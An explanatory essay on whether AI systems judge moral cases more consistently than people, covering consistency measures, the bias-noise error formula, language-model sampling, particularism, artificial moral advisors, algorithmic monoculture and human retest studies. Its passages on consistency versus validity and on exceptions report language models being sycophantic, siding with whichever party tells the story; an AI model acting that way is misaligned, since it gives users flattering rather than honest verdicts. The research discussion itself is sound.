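# Whether AI can make more consistent moral decisions than individual people, and whether morality is only what people are taught

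## The claim, the counterclaim and the terms they use

Machine ethics is the part of AI ethics that deals with the moral behaviour of machines. Until this century it was mostly a subject for science fiction. How well machines judge is now a practical question, because people ask chatbots who was in the wrong in their quarrels and American courts use risk-scoring software in bail and sentencing decisions.

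A common claim is that an AI system could apply moral rules more consistently than any one person. People judge badly when they are tired, drunk or ill, and they favour themselves when they have something to gain. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, counts this among the reasons for handing some moral decisions to machines. He adds that an institution that commits to one AI system comes close to fixing its policy in advance, that outsiders can test the system on many inputs, and that nobody can bribe it. Conitzer does not say that these advantages outweigh the risks, and he concedes that AI systems have unfair biases too, for example from their training data.

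The counterclaim is that moral judgement rests on emotion and on living a human life, so consistency is the wrong test. On this view, a system that has never depended on anyone's word can at best copy the verdicts of people who have. In philosophy, sentimentalism is the view that moral judgements consist in emotions or depend on them.

Both the claim and the counterclaim raise the older question of whether moral judgement is only what parents, teachers and neighbours have taught people. If it is, a machine could presumably learn it from examples too, but if it is something more, examples may not be enough. Much of the argument goes wrong early because "consistent" and "taught" each have several meanings.

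### Three kinds of consistency

Suppose Ana promises to help her brother move house on Saturday. That morning a friend offers her a concert ticket, and she goes to the concert instead. Did she do wrong?

Repeat consistency means giving the same verdict when the same case comes up again. A judge lacks it if they condemn Ana on Monday, then excuse her on Thursday after reading the same account of her case. Since the account didn't change, the difference in verdicts came from the judge.

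Invariance means giving the same verdict when only morally irrelevant features change. In Ana's case, the verdict should stay the same if the move falls on a Sunday, if it rains, or if the paragraph opens with the brother. A verdict that changes for such reasons is called a flip. Other changes should matter. If Ana had spent the day at a hospital with an injured child, a judge who still condemned her would be ignoring a morally relevant fact. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) therefore require verdicts both to stay the same while the morally relevant features do and to respond when those features change. The second requirement is needed because a judge who answered "wrong" to every case would fully satisfy the first.

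Repeat consistency and invariance are easy to confuse in an experiment, because a judge who gives different verdicts on the same text will also do so when the wording changes. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) separated the two using 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers who was at fault. They gave each unaltered text three times to each of four language models from 2024–25, and a model's verdicts varied in 4 to 13% of cases. Small edits, such as changing a detail about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, hardly more than re-running the original text would have. Retelling the dispute from another point of view flipped 24.3%.

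Some of those 24.3% may not be mistakes. Rewriting a first-person confession as a neutral report about "the main person" leaves the conflict the same, but a reader may fairly take the confession as evidence about the person confessing. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva themselves suggest that the models treat the narrator's perspective as a cue to the social context. Counting flips requires first deciding what is morally irrelevant, which is itself a moral judgement.

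Coherence is about whether verdicts on different cases fit together. Suppose a judge compares Ana's broken promise with a lie (she tells her brother that she is ill) and a theft (she takes money from his wallet). He ranks the broken promise as worse than the lie, the lie as worse than the theft, and the theft as worse than the broken promise. Even if he gives the same answers every time, in any wording, no ranking of the three wrongs fits them all. If Ana asked him which to avoid most, his answer would depend on which pair he compared last. Libert and colleagues regard such cycles as an unambiguous sign of incoherence.

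Their own experiments use a related test, which they call monotonicity. The harm to the brother increases along a single scale across versions of the case: he waits an hour, then he loses the deposit on the van, then he loses the flat. A judge may condemn Ana in every version or begin to condemn her at some point as the harm grows. A judge who condemns her, excuses her and then condemns her again is not following any rule about harm. The restriction to a single scale matters because people legitimately disagree about how to trade one value against another.

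So "AI is more consistent than people" is at least three claims, and one could easily be true of a system while the others are false.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Suppose a judge thinks that promises to relatives never bind. His verdicts would fit together perfectly even if we asked him about Ana again, reworded the story, or had him rank it against anything else. Most people would say that he is wrong every time. His verdicts lack validity. A verdict is valid if it is right, or at least rests on morally relevant reasons.

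The two properties meet in a formula from statistics. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, and noise is unwanted variation between verdicts that ought to be the same. As the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, they add up like this:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right sentence for a certain burglary is 12 months. A human judge gives 9 months half the time and 15 months the other half. His sentences average 12 months, so his bias is 0. Each one misses by 3 months, so his noise (the standard deviation of his sentences) is 3, and his score is 0² + 3² = 9. A machine gives every burglar 16 months. Its bias is 4, its noise is 0, and its score is 4² + 0² = 16. The machine's higher score means it is less accurate than the judge, even though it is perfectly consistent.

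The result would reverse if the machine were always 2 months too harsh, since it would then score 4, better than the judge. The two would be equally accurate if the machine's bias were 3 months, the same size as the judge's noise. Anyone who wants to replace noisy people with a steady machine on grounds of accuracy therefore needs an estimate of the machine's bias, and evidence of its steadiness cannot provide one.

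Accuracy may not be all that matters, though. A burglar who serves 15 months while his neighbour serves 9 for the same offence can complain of unequal treatment. Burglars sentenced by the machine have no such complaint against one another, though each serves four months too long. The formula has no term for that kind of fairness. It also matters whose variation counts as noise. Kahneman is mainly interested in differences between people who do the same job, such as judges or insurance underwriters, and he treats one person's inconsistency as a separate matter. A single machine that heard every case would remove the differences between judges, but it would also apply the same bias to every defendant, with no chance of a more lenient judge.

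All of this assumed that 12 months was the right sentence, but left open who decides that. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran into the same difficulty when they applied the formula to language models. They put each question to a model at least 30 times or so and split its errors into bias and variance, which is noise squared. Because bias has a meaning only relative to a target, they made this split only for tasks that had a definite one, such as science questions with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. For open-ended questions about AI safety, they reported only the variance. They also calculated the share of total error that came from variance. On that measure, the judge above scores 9/9, or 1, and the machine scores 0/16, or 0, so a sentencer can score 0 and still be the worse of the two.

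Moral questions mostly resemble the open-ended kind. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva note that "correctness" is undefined in normative judgement, so nobody can dismiss changes in a verdict as random error around a known truth. Conitzer similarly points out that logic, probability and strategic reasoning each have a mathematical framework that experts accept, but moral reasoning does not. Only the noise half of the formula can still be used. Kahneman points out that an organisation can measure noise without knowing the correct answer, by giving several people the same case and looking at how much their answers vary. This probably helps to explain why so much research on moral judgement in machines is about consistency, which researchers can measure without first settling what is right.

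Measuring a judge's consistency tells us something about how often he can be right. If the question about Ana has a right answer, yes or no, and a judge condemns her on 7 readings out of 10, he is right on either 7 or 3 of them. Inconsistency therefore limits how often a judge can be right, but a perfectly consistent judge could be anywhere from always right to always wrong. Libert and colleagues accordingly treat structural conditions such as stability and monotonicity as the minimum a system must meet before it makes sense to ask whether it follows the right values.

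A model can also become more consistent without becoming less sycophantic or more accurate. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small language model argue moral dilemmas drawn from classic novels, compare its own arguments in pairs, and learn from the ones it preferred. Swapping the order of two options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous scenarios before training and 6.6% afterwards. Its sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking, hardly changed (45.3% before, 44.0% after), and its accuracy at matching fables with their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The study used one small model with a single training run for each set-up, and a fable may have more than one defensible moral. The sycophancy result is harder to dismiss because interpreting it requires no agreed moral theory. If a model takes Ana's side when Ana tells the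 story and her brother's side when he tells it, we can tell that at least one of the verdicts is suspect without knowing which.

A verdict can also be right for a bad reason. Libert and colleagues take up a distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for the reasons that make them acceptable. A system that condemned Ana because the word "promise" appeared in the text would perform well on cases like hers, but it would also condemn someone who broke a promise to help rob a shop.

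### How a language model comes to give a verdict

A large language model begins as a program for predicting text. Its developers run it over an enormous body of writing and adjust it until it gives high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. That writing includes novels, court judgments and advice columns, so a model that predicts it well also predicts how people blame and excuse each other. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further to shape how it behaves, for instance on sample conversations and on rankings of better and worse replies. Some developers start from written principles. InfoQ (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic generates such conversations and rankings using the document that sets out its intentions for its Claude models. When a user asks about Ana, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the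 software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. If "wrong" has a probability of 70% at the decisive point and "understandable" has 30%, about three in ten identical questions will get the answer "understandable".

A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Libert and colleagues found that temperature alone could move the rate of violations in their tests by up to 48 percentage points. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, yet repeating a question often still produces different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 put his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York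 City". The responses differed because computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and on a shared server that order depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. Fixing the order made all 1,000 texts identical.

An engineer can thus more or less switch on repeat consistency, with some loss of speed, and it means less in a machine than in a person. At temperature 0, a model that gives condemning Ana a 51% probability and not condemning her 49% will condemn her every time. The two probabilities are still nearly equal, and a slightly different wording may change the verdict.

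Developers also do not always want the strict rule-follower that the claim assumes. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* grants that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. It still generally favours cultivating judgement, because rules often fail to anticipate the situation, and it accepts some loss of predictability.

### Three readings of "morality is what people are taught"

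The causal reading is that people's moral judgements come only from teaching. On this reading, Ana's neighbours condemn her because their parents and schools brought them up to keep promises. This is a factual claim, so studies of children and cultures can provide evidence for or against it. Moral nativists reject it because they think part of moral judgement is inborn.

The constitutive reading is about what makes a moral judgement true. On this reading, Ana did wrong only because her community teaches that promises bind, and in a community that taught otherwise, spending that Saturday at the concert would have been fine. This does not follow from the causal reading, though people often assume it does. Children learn their multiplication tables from teachers, but 7 × 8 would still be 56 if every school taught 54. Convention does settle which side of the road to drive on, however, and philosophers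 disagree about whether morality is more like arithmetic or more like traffic rules.

On the learnability reading, a learner shown enough verdicts on enough cases will judge new cases as a competent person would. A machine that learns morality from human verdicts needs only this reading to be true, not the other two. Conitzer doubts that today's training environments are rich enough for an AI system to learn ethics from scratch, and he thinks that learning from human moral decisions is perhaps the most promising approach for now. That approach could work even if the nativists are right, because the written record would include the verdicts of an inborn sense of fairness. The best argument for the counterclaim is that the approach could also fail even if upbringing explains all of morality. Parents teach a child to keep promises partly by being visibly hurt when the child breaks one, and a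 body of text contains only descriptions of the hurt.

The choice of reading also affects how researchers can use the error formula. If the constitutive reading is true, the right answer is whatever the community teaches, and researchers could in principle measure a machine's bias with a survey. But it would also follow that a community which taught that slavery was acceptable had no bias. If the constitutive reading is false, a machine that faithfully reproduces human verdicts also reproduces their errors, which is the worry Conitzer raises about imperfect human teachers. Averaging the verdicts of a thousand teachers would remove most of the noise but would not correct a mistake they all share.

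## Philosophical arguments for and against a machine that applies moral rules

The oldest argument for such a machine is that judges should treat like cases alike. If Ana did wrong by going to the concert, so did anyone else who broke the same kind of promise for the same kind of reason. A judge who condemns Ana but excuses his niece for the same thing has treated one of them unfairly, whichever verdict was right. People accept rules partly to avoid such unfairness. *Virtues and rules* uses as an epigraph Samuel Johnson's remark that people will submit to any rule that leaves them "exempted from the Tyranny of Caprice and Chance". *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* makes the argument using Immanuel Kant's view that moral rules must be ones that everybody could follow. Emotions often keep people from applying such rules evenly, whereas developers could program the rules into a machine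 that has no interests of its own.

Consistency is not enough to make someone a good judge, because a judge who accepts that like cases should be treated alike must still decide which similarities matter. Someone who condemned every promise-breaker whose name begins with A, and nobody else, would be treating like cases alike by his own standard.

### The ideal observer and the artificial moral advisor

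Ideal observer theory is the view that calling an act wrong means claiming that a suitably perfect spectator would disapprove of it. The philosopher Jason Kawall notes that readers have found the idea in David Hume and Adam Smith, and regards a 1952 paper by Roderick Firth as perhaps its best-known defence.

Firth's observer has six traits. It is omniscient about non-moral facts, so it knows what Ana's brother lost that Saturday and what she expected him to lose. It is omnipercipient, so it can picture and use all those facts at once, whereas a human judge would lose track of some. It is disinterested, so it does not favour Ana because of who she is. It is dispassionate, so anger at her does not sway it. It is consistent, and it is otherwise a normal human being. Firth did not limit its knowledge to the morally relevant facts, because deciding which facts are relevant would have assumed an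 answer to the question his theory was meant to settle.

Critics objected that nobody fits the description of an ideal observer. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) reply in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* that software could come closer than people do. Their proposed advisor would recommend an action and leave the decision to the user.

Suppose a user who cares about animals wants to book a restaurant. She first tells the software what matters to her. If she has no worked-out principles, she answers questions about what she would think right in various situations, and the software derives rules from her answers and stores them for later. Moral experts have already set filters that block some criteria, so that the software doesn't advise anyone to kill or steal. The software then gathers the facts relevant to her criteria, such as which restaurants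 serve vegetarian food or avoid meat from intensive farms. It compares each option with her criteria and returns the best match and a ranking of the others.

A user can refuse the machine's advice, and Giubilini and Savulescu think that such refusals would be useful. A user who asks for strictly utilitarian advice, which aims at the greatest total benefit, may be told to give half her income to charity. She might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that she is not a utilitarian. When people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree, philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium.

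The advisor falls short of Firth's observer because software cannot collect every fact. It needs a test of relevance, which it takes from the user, so two people who ask about the same broken promise can get opposite advice. If Ana's criteria put spontaneity first and her brother's put family first, each will receive consistent advice, but their verdicts on the same case will differ. The advisor would make people more faithful to their own principles, which is a benefit, but it would not make the treatment of promise-breakers more even. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore promise only repeat consistency, in which the same user gets the same advice about the same case each time.

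Researchers are still developing the idea, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a version that combines several language models. But in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) doubt that developers would or should personalise such advisors. A chatbot that serves millions of people with principles its developer chose is closer to a single judge for everyone. It is better than a personalised advisor at treating like cases alike, but worse at respecting the user's own values.

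### Getting the rules from examples

A program can also infer rules from experts' verdicts. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, describes an early attempt, MedEthEx, which Giubilini and Savulescu point to as a model. The program dealt with a single dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment and a care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

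The researchers described each option by how far it satisfied or violated three duties, on a scale from +2 to −2. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life because he has an irrational fear of medicines:

| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +1 |

Ethicists favour trying again here. From four such cases, the program inferred the general rule that the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or forgo a great benefit. Those four cases were enough to settle all 18 combinations the dilemma allowed.

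Anyone can read this rule and argue with it. But people made many of the moral judgements before the program started. They decided that three duties were enough, that a fear of medicines makes a refusal less than fully autonomous, and that overriding such a refusal counts as −1 and not −2. The program then applied those judgements consistently.

### Why the rulebook may be impossible to write

McDowell (1979) argued in *Virtue and Reason* that nobody could write down everything a good judge knows. Following Aristotle, he held that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. He thought that however subtle a code was, there would be cases where applying it mechanically would seem wrong even to its author.

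Suppose we try to write the code for Ana. "Keep your promises" fails when a child is injured, so we add "except in an emergency" and then have to define an emergency. A broken leg surely counts, but a friend's panic before an exam may or may not, depending on the friend and on how much the brother needs help. We could add more clauses, but each would contain another word that takes judgement to apply. People need good judgement to use the list sensibly, and they will not get it from the list itself.

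*Virtue and reason III* (2019), a teaching handout on McDowell's essay, sets out a further argument from hard cases. When two thoughtful people have exhausted their reasons and still disagree, one of them may say "You just don't see it." If moral judgment were deducing verdicts from principles, such a case would be hard only because nobody had been clever enough to finish the deduction. McDowell thought that some cases are hard because seeing the right thing to do in them is not a matter of deduction.

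Neither argument is a proof. A case that a moral code handles badly shows that this code is incomplete, but a better one might handle it. A committed utilitarian can also reply that when a verdict "strikes us as wrong", we should correct our reaction. Still, the burden of proof seems to lie with whoever claims to have the complete code, since philosophers have been trying to write one for a very long time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives this history as a chief motive for particularism, since brilliant people have looked for true moral principles and no principle has won wide agreement.

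Jonathan Dancy is the leading defender of particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. His main argument is holism about reasons. PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* summarises this as the idea that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may be irrelevant or even count against it in another. Ana's enjoyment of the concert is a small point in favour of going, but if she enjoyed the thought of her brother carrying the sofa alone, her enjoyment would count against going.

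This goes beyond the more familiar point that duties conflict. The earlier philosopher W. D. Ross held that keeping a promise always counts in favour of an act, though a weightier duty may override it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes him as accepting principles about which considerations count but rejecting exceptionless principles about what to do overall. MedEthEx follows Ross's view and adds an inferred rule to settle the conflicts. If Dancy is right, that view is mistaken, because no column in the table is certain to count the same way in every case.

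Dancy's version is probably too strong. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons*, objects that Dancy's examples involve reasons that are not ultimate. Enjoyment can count for or against an act in Ana's case, but perhaps only because it stands in for something deeper, such as whether she wishes her brother well, and that may always count the same way. Crisp adds that some principles are hard to doubt, for instance that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. *Turning on Default Reasons* objects that if any fact can be a reason in a suitable context, then cruelty starts out no more morally relevant than the colour of the removal van. Some particularists answer that certain facts are reasons by default, but the paper argues that most ways of distinguishing these facts from others are either implausible or not enough to meet the objection.

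McDowell's more modest claim survives these objections. There may be some considerations that always count, and still no formula for combining them.

In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) make a psychological version of the argument against Giubilini and Savulescu. The advisor needs stable principles to work from, and they argue that people do not have them. A filter against racial discrimination could conflict with a user's wish to favour minority-owned businesses, and a filter against all violence would fail someone who could stop an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu expect such exceptions to be rare, but Liu and colleagues reply that moral values conflict every day. Values also change, sometimes overnight, as when someone watches the video of George Floyd's murder, and the advisor would keep using the old settings. Liu and colleagues conclude that shifting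 priorities from case to case is a necessary or valuable feature of human thinking, and that particularism fits it better than a fixed set of principles does.

People sometimes change their moral judgements for a reason, such as learning something new, and sometimes reverse them because of how a question is worded. Liu and colleagues show that human judgement varies, but a consistent advisor might still be right to resist the reversals caused by wording.

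### Does the argument apply to machines that learn?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) used uncodifiability against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without direct human control. John Danaher, in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), sets out their argument like this:

1. For autonomous weapons to exercise moral judgement, moral judgement must be codifiable.
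2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues focused mostly on premise 2. Danaher thinks premise 2 is uncertain and premise 1 overlooks machine learning. A programmer can give a machine many sample cases and a statistical method for finding patterns in them, without stating a moral principle.

Language models have made this reply much stronger than it was in 2015. Developers may train a model on written principles, but nobody wrote down the full rule by which it condemns or excuses Ana. A defender of the argument could answer that a trained model is still a very long code, because it is a finite set of numbers with a fixed procedure for using them. But a human brain is finite too, so if no finite system could judge well, people couldn't either. Uncodifiability is more plausible as a claim about rules that one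 person could write down and another could follow without already having good judgement, but on that reading premise 1 is false.

A trained machine may still judge badly, because any set of examples fits more than one rule. If every excused promise-breaker in the training data had been at a hospital, a model might learn to excuse emergencies or to excuse anyone who mentions a hospital. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares training data to legal precedent. When several rules fit the precedents equally well, a judge chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy, then gives reasons that later judges can use. Developers similarly try to instil principles that guide a model where its training data leave several answers open. Only experiments can show whether a given model has learned the intended rule.

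Learning from examples gets around the missing rulebook, but it gives up rules that people can inspect. Part of the attraction of a rule-applying machine was that people could read its rules in advance and hold it to them. They can do this with MedEthEx, whose rule fits in a sentence, but not with a language model, whose "rule" is spread over billions of numbers. People can still inspect the model's record. Outsiders can also test it, as Conitzer points out, and they can give it far more cases than any human judge would sit through. But testers can't include the cases that nobody thought of, which are the ones McDowell's argument is about.

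Returning to written rules would not fully solve this. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman argues that following abstract rules such as the laws of war is much harder than it seems, because the rules differ in kind, their meaning varies, and applying them requires reasoning about the whole situation. For example, a weapon instructed to spare civilians must still identify who is a civilian.

Purves and colleagues also object that even a machine with an excellent record would not act for the right reasons. Danaher uses an invented comparison to show that insisting on right reasons could mean accepting more mistakes. A human soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and misreads the field, so he selects a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. A weapon that cannot use moral reasons does so 5% of the time. People near the target would presumably prefer the weapon. Purves and colleagues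 answer that just war theory, the traditional ethics of warfare, requires combatants to act for the right reasons, though they accept that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this. Their objection is most persuasive where people are owed a decision made for the right reasons, as when a defendant wants a court to consider her excuse even if the verdict would be the same without doing so.

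### The objection from scale

Even a machine that judges better than most people could do harm if everyone used it. Suppose nine judges hear a case, each is right 70% of the time, and the majority decides. The panel is right whenever at least five of its members are, and the chance of that is

P = Σ (from k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.90

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of nine. Now replace the judges with nine copies of a model that is right 80% of the time. Each copy is better than each judge, but all nine give the same answer, so together they are still right only 80% of the time.

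The calculation assumes that the judges err independently. Given the right answer, learning that one judge missed it must tell us nothing about whether the next one will. Real judges share schools, newspapers and prejudices. Suppose a fifth of defendants belong to a group that all nine judges are prejudiced against. Each judge is right about 30% of these defendants and 80% of the others, which still averages 70%. If the judges' remaining errors are independent, the results are:

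| | One judge | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants in the group | 30% | 10% |
| Other defendants | 80% | 98% |
| All defendants | 70% | 80% |

The panel no longer has any advantage over the model. For defendants in the group, its votes are right only a third as often as any single judge would have been.

A model that learned from these judges might do no better. If it always gave the verdict each judge was most likely to give, it would be wrong about every member of the group and right about everyone else. It would also score 80% overall, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model's mistakes are scattered or always fall on the same people.

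Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision by a single employer is not usually a special moral concern, because the applicant can try another. But when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, one arbitrary judgement can shut a person out of a range of opportunities. If nine employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 30% of the time, independently, all nine will reject her in about two cases out of 100,000. If they all use the model that is right 80% of the time, all nine will reject her in one case out of five.

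Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that sharing an algorithm can also hurt its users. In their mathematical model, two firms take turns hiring from the same pool. If both use the same ranking, the second firm hires the next candidate on the list. If they use separate evaluators, the second firm gets an independent assessment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under some conditions each firm gains by adopting a more accurate shared algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had adopted it.

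Scale also has an advantage, because correcting one model corrects every copy. Conitzer suggests that people periodically review a sample of automated decisions, more often when the decisions matter more. This works only if the reviewers don't share the model's error and can still recognise it. Liu and colleagues warn of "moral deskilling", in which people who leave moral deliberation to an advisor get out of practice, and a society that relied on one advisor would have few people left to notice the advisor's mistakes.

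### Exceptions and favours

A judge may excuse Ana for breaking a promise because she spent Saturday at the hospital with an injured child, or because she is his niece. Either way, he departs from the rule that people must keep their promises. Aristotle thought it a virtue to correct a law where its general wording failed to foresee the case, and he called this virtue equity. The hospital excuse fits that description. The judge would accept it from a stranger or from someone he disliked, so he is still treating like cases alike. Excusing Ana because she is his niece is favouritism, since he would not excuse a stranger who had gone to the concert.

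Whether it is acceptable to favor a relative also depends on a person's role. Nobody would call Ana corrupt for putting her brother's move ahead of a stranger's because he is her brother, but a judge who gave her own brother's complaint extra weight for the same reason would be abusing her position.

Particularism makes favouritism harder to detect. If a good judge sees what a case requires but cannot state a principle, he can only tell those who disagree, "You just don't see it", and a judge who is protecting his niece can say the same. Courts deal with this partly by requiring reasons. In Caputo's account, a judge's reasons can be used in later cases, so an exception for Ana's hospital visit will help the next person who breaks a promise in order to care for an injured child. The judge protecting his niece cannot give his real reason without inviting every other concert-goer to ask why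 it does not cover them.

A language model has no niece to favor, but a sycophantic one makes exceptions for its user. A model that condemned Ana despite the hospital visit would have the opposite fault of refusing an exception when there is good reason for one. Testers can check for sycophancy by changing who tells the story, and for rigidity by adding the injured child.

People could also keep the power to make exceptions, though Conitzer notes that letting them overrule a machine restores some of the discretion the machine was supposed to remove. He suggests allowing it only when a supermajority of human judges agrees. Even if one judge were Ana's uncle, the panel would probably excuse the hospital visit but not the concert.

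## Repeat tests and court records: how consistent people are

Giving moral decisions to a machine for the sake of consistency makes sense only if people are inconsistent enough for it to matter. The simplest way to find out is to ask people about the same case twice, but psychologists have rarely done this with moral judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) reviewed the field in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* and knew of only one earlier study that had set out to do it.

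### The same dilemma a week later

In one study, 288 people, nearly all of them British, answered six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway trolley is to push a man into its path. People answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning neither. Six to eight days later they answered the same dilemmas again, in the same order. Only the characters' names had changed, to make people less likely to remember the stories.

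Almost half of the ratings (49%) changed, by nearly two points on average. A change from 6 to 7 hardly matters, but 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person switched between favouring and opposing the sacrifice. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint.

| Dilemma | Correlation between the two weeks | Ratings that moved | Ratings that crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
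| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

The correlation would be 1 if everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first week's answers didn't help predict the second's. It is an awkward measure of consistency because it can be low even when few people change their answers. The transplant dilemma had the fewest changes but one of the lowest correlations, probably because most people gave similar answers, leaving little variation for the correlation to measure. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted the reversals for a similar reason. Psychologists often accept a correlation of 0.70 for a questionnaire, but that convention doesn't establish whether a philosopher should trust a verdict.

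In the earlier study, Helzer and colleagues (2017) asked people for yes-or-no answers to five such dilemmas, and asked some of them again at least eight days later. They averaged each person's five answers before comparing the two sessions, also got a correlation of 0.66, and concluded that people were highly consistent. But that result depends on the measure, because averaging can hide changes in individual answers. Someone who approved of three sacrifices each time would look perfectly stable, even if they were not the same three. People seem to have a fairly steady leaning for or against sacrificing one to save many, but a less steady view of any particular case. Consistency on particular cases matters more to a defendant, who gets a verdict on one case.

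Nearly everyone also stayed on the same side in most dilemmas, though about half changed sides on one or two. Of the participants, 46% never crossed the midpoint on any dilemma, a third did so on one, and about 5% did so on three or more. The study therefore didn't find a distinct group of very inconsistent people whom a court could avoid appointing as judges.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's result was not unusual compared with repeat tests of other moral questionnaires, whose correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. This suggests that the inconsistency isn't peculiar to their dilemmas, which philosophers designed to be hard and which few people will ever face. The comparison is rough, since the other tests used different scales and delays. People who earn a dollar for a survey may also not think very hard about it, and might be more consistent if a real life were at stake. The researchers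 dropped everyone who failed an attention test, but they accept that they can't rule out this explanation.

### Changing one's mind for a reason

People who change a moral judgment between two rounds of a test may simply have thought about it more. To check this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought people back for a third round after another six to eight days, and 241 gave usable answers. If people had changed their minds for a good reason, the change should have lasted. But those who had crossed the midpoint of the rating scale between the first and second rounds had nearly five times the odds of crossing it again between the second and third, compared with everyone else.

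The researchers also asked people whether they had thought about or discussed the dilemmas between rounds, and 16% said that doing so had changed their minds. These people accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds, and some of those reversals may have been unrelated to the thinking or discussion. If reflection were behind the changes, one would expect people who scored higher on tests of open-mindedness and reflection to change their answers more often, but they did not do so noticeably.

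This doesn't prove that the remaining changes were arbitrary. People often don't know why they changed their minds, and one of the personality scales turned out to be unreliable. Someone torn between "save the five" and "don't kill the one" might also weigh them slightly differently each week and so go back and forth, without being careless or learning anything new. It would be odd to call that a reasoned change of mind, though, and a judge who wavered this way would still treat similar prisoners differently in different weeks.

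The reasons people's moral verdicts change are not well understood. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention tiredness, alcohol and bad smells as possible causes, but for each they cite at least one study that found an effect and another that casts doubt on it.

### Order and wording

Other experiments test whether people's moral judgments stay the same when something that should not matter changes, such as the order in which they read two dilemmas. In the Switch dilemma, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side-track where it will kill one. In the Push dilemma, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone into the boxcar's path. Most people accept flipping the switch and reject pushing. But people who read Push first judge flipping the switch more harshly than people who read Switch first.

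*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found order effects of about the same size in professional philosophers as in other people, even though philosophers know these cases well and argue about them for a living. The follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. To test whether reflection reduced the effect, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half of each group wait 15 seconds before answering and told them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

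On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated flipping the switch 3.2 when they read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second. The share who rated Switch and Push as equally bad or good was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else, even those who said they were experts on these dilemmas or had held a stable opinion about them beforehand. Instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people took but did not reduce the effect of order. The Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed these findings.

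Someone who has just condemned pushing a man may reasonably want to judge flipping a switch the same way, since both kill one person to save five. But people who read the switch case first mostly didn't use the same reasoning to conclude that pushing is fine.

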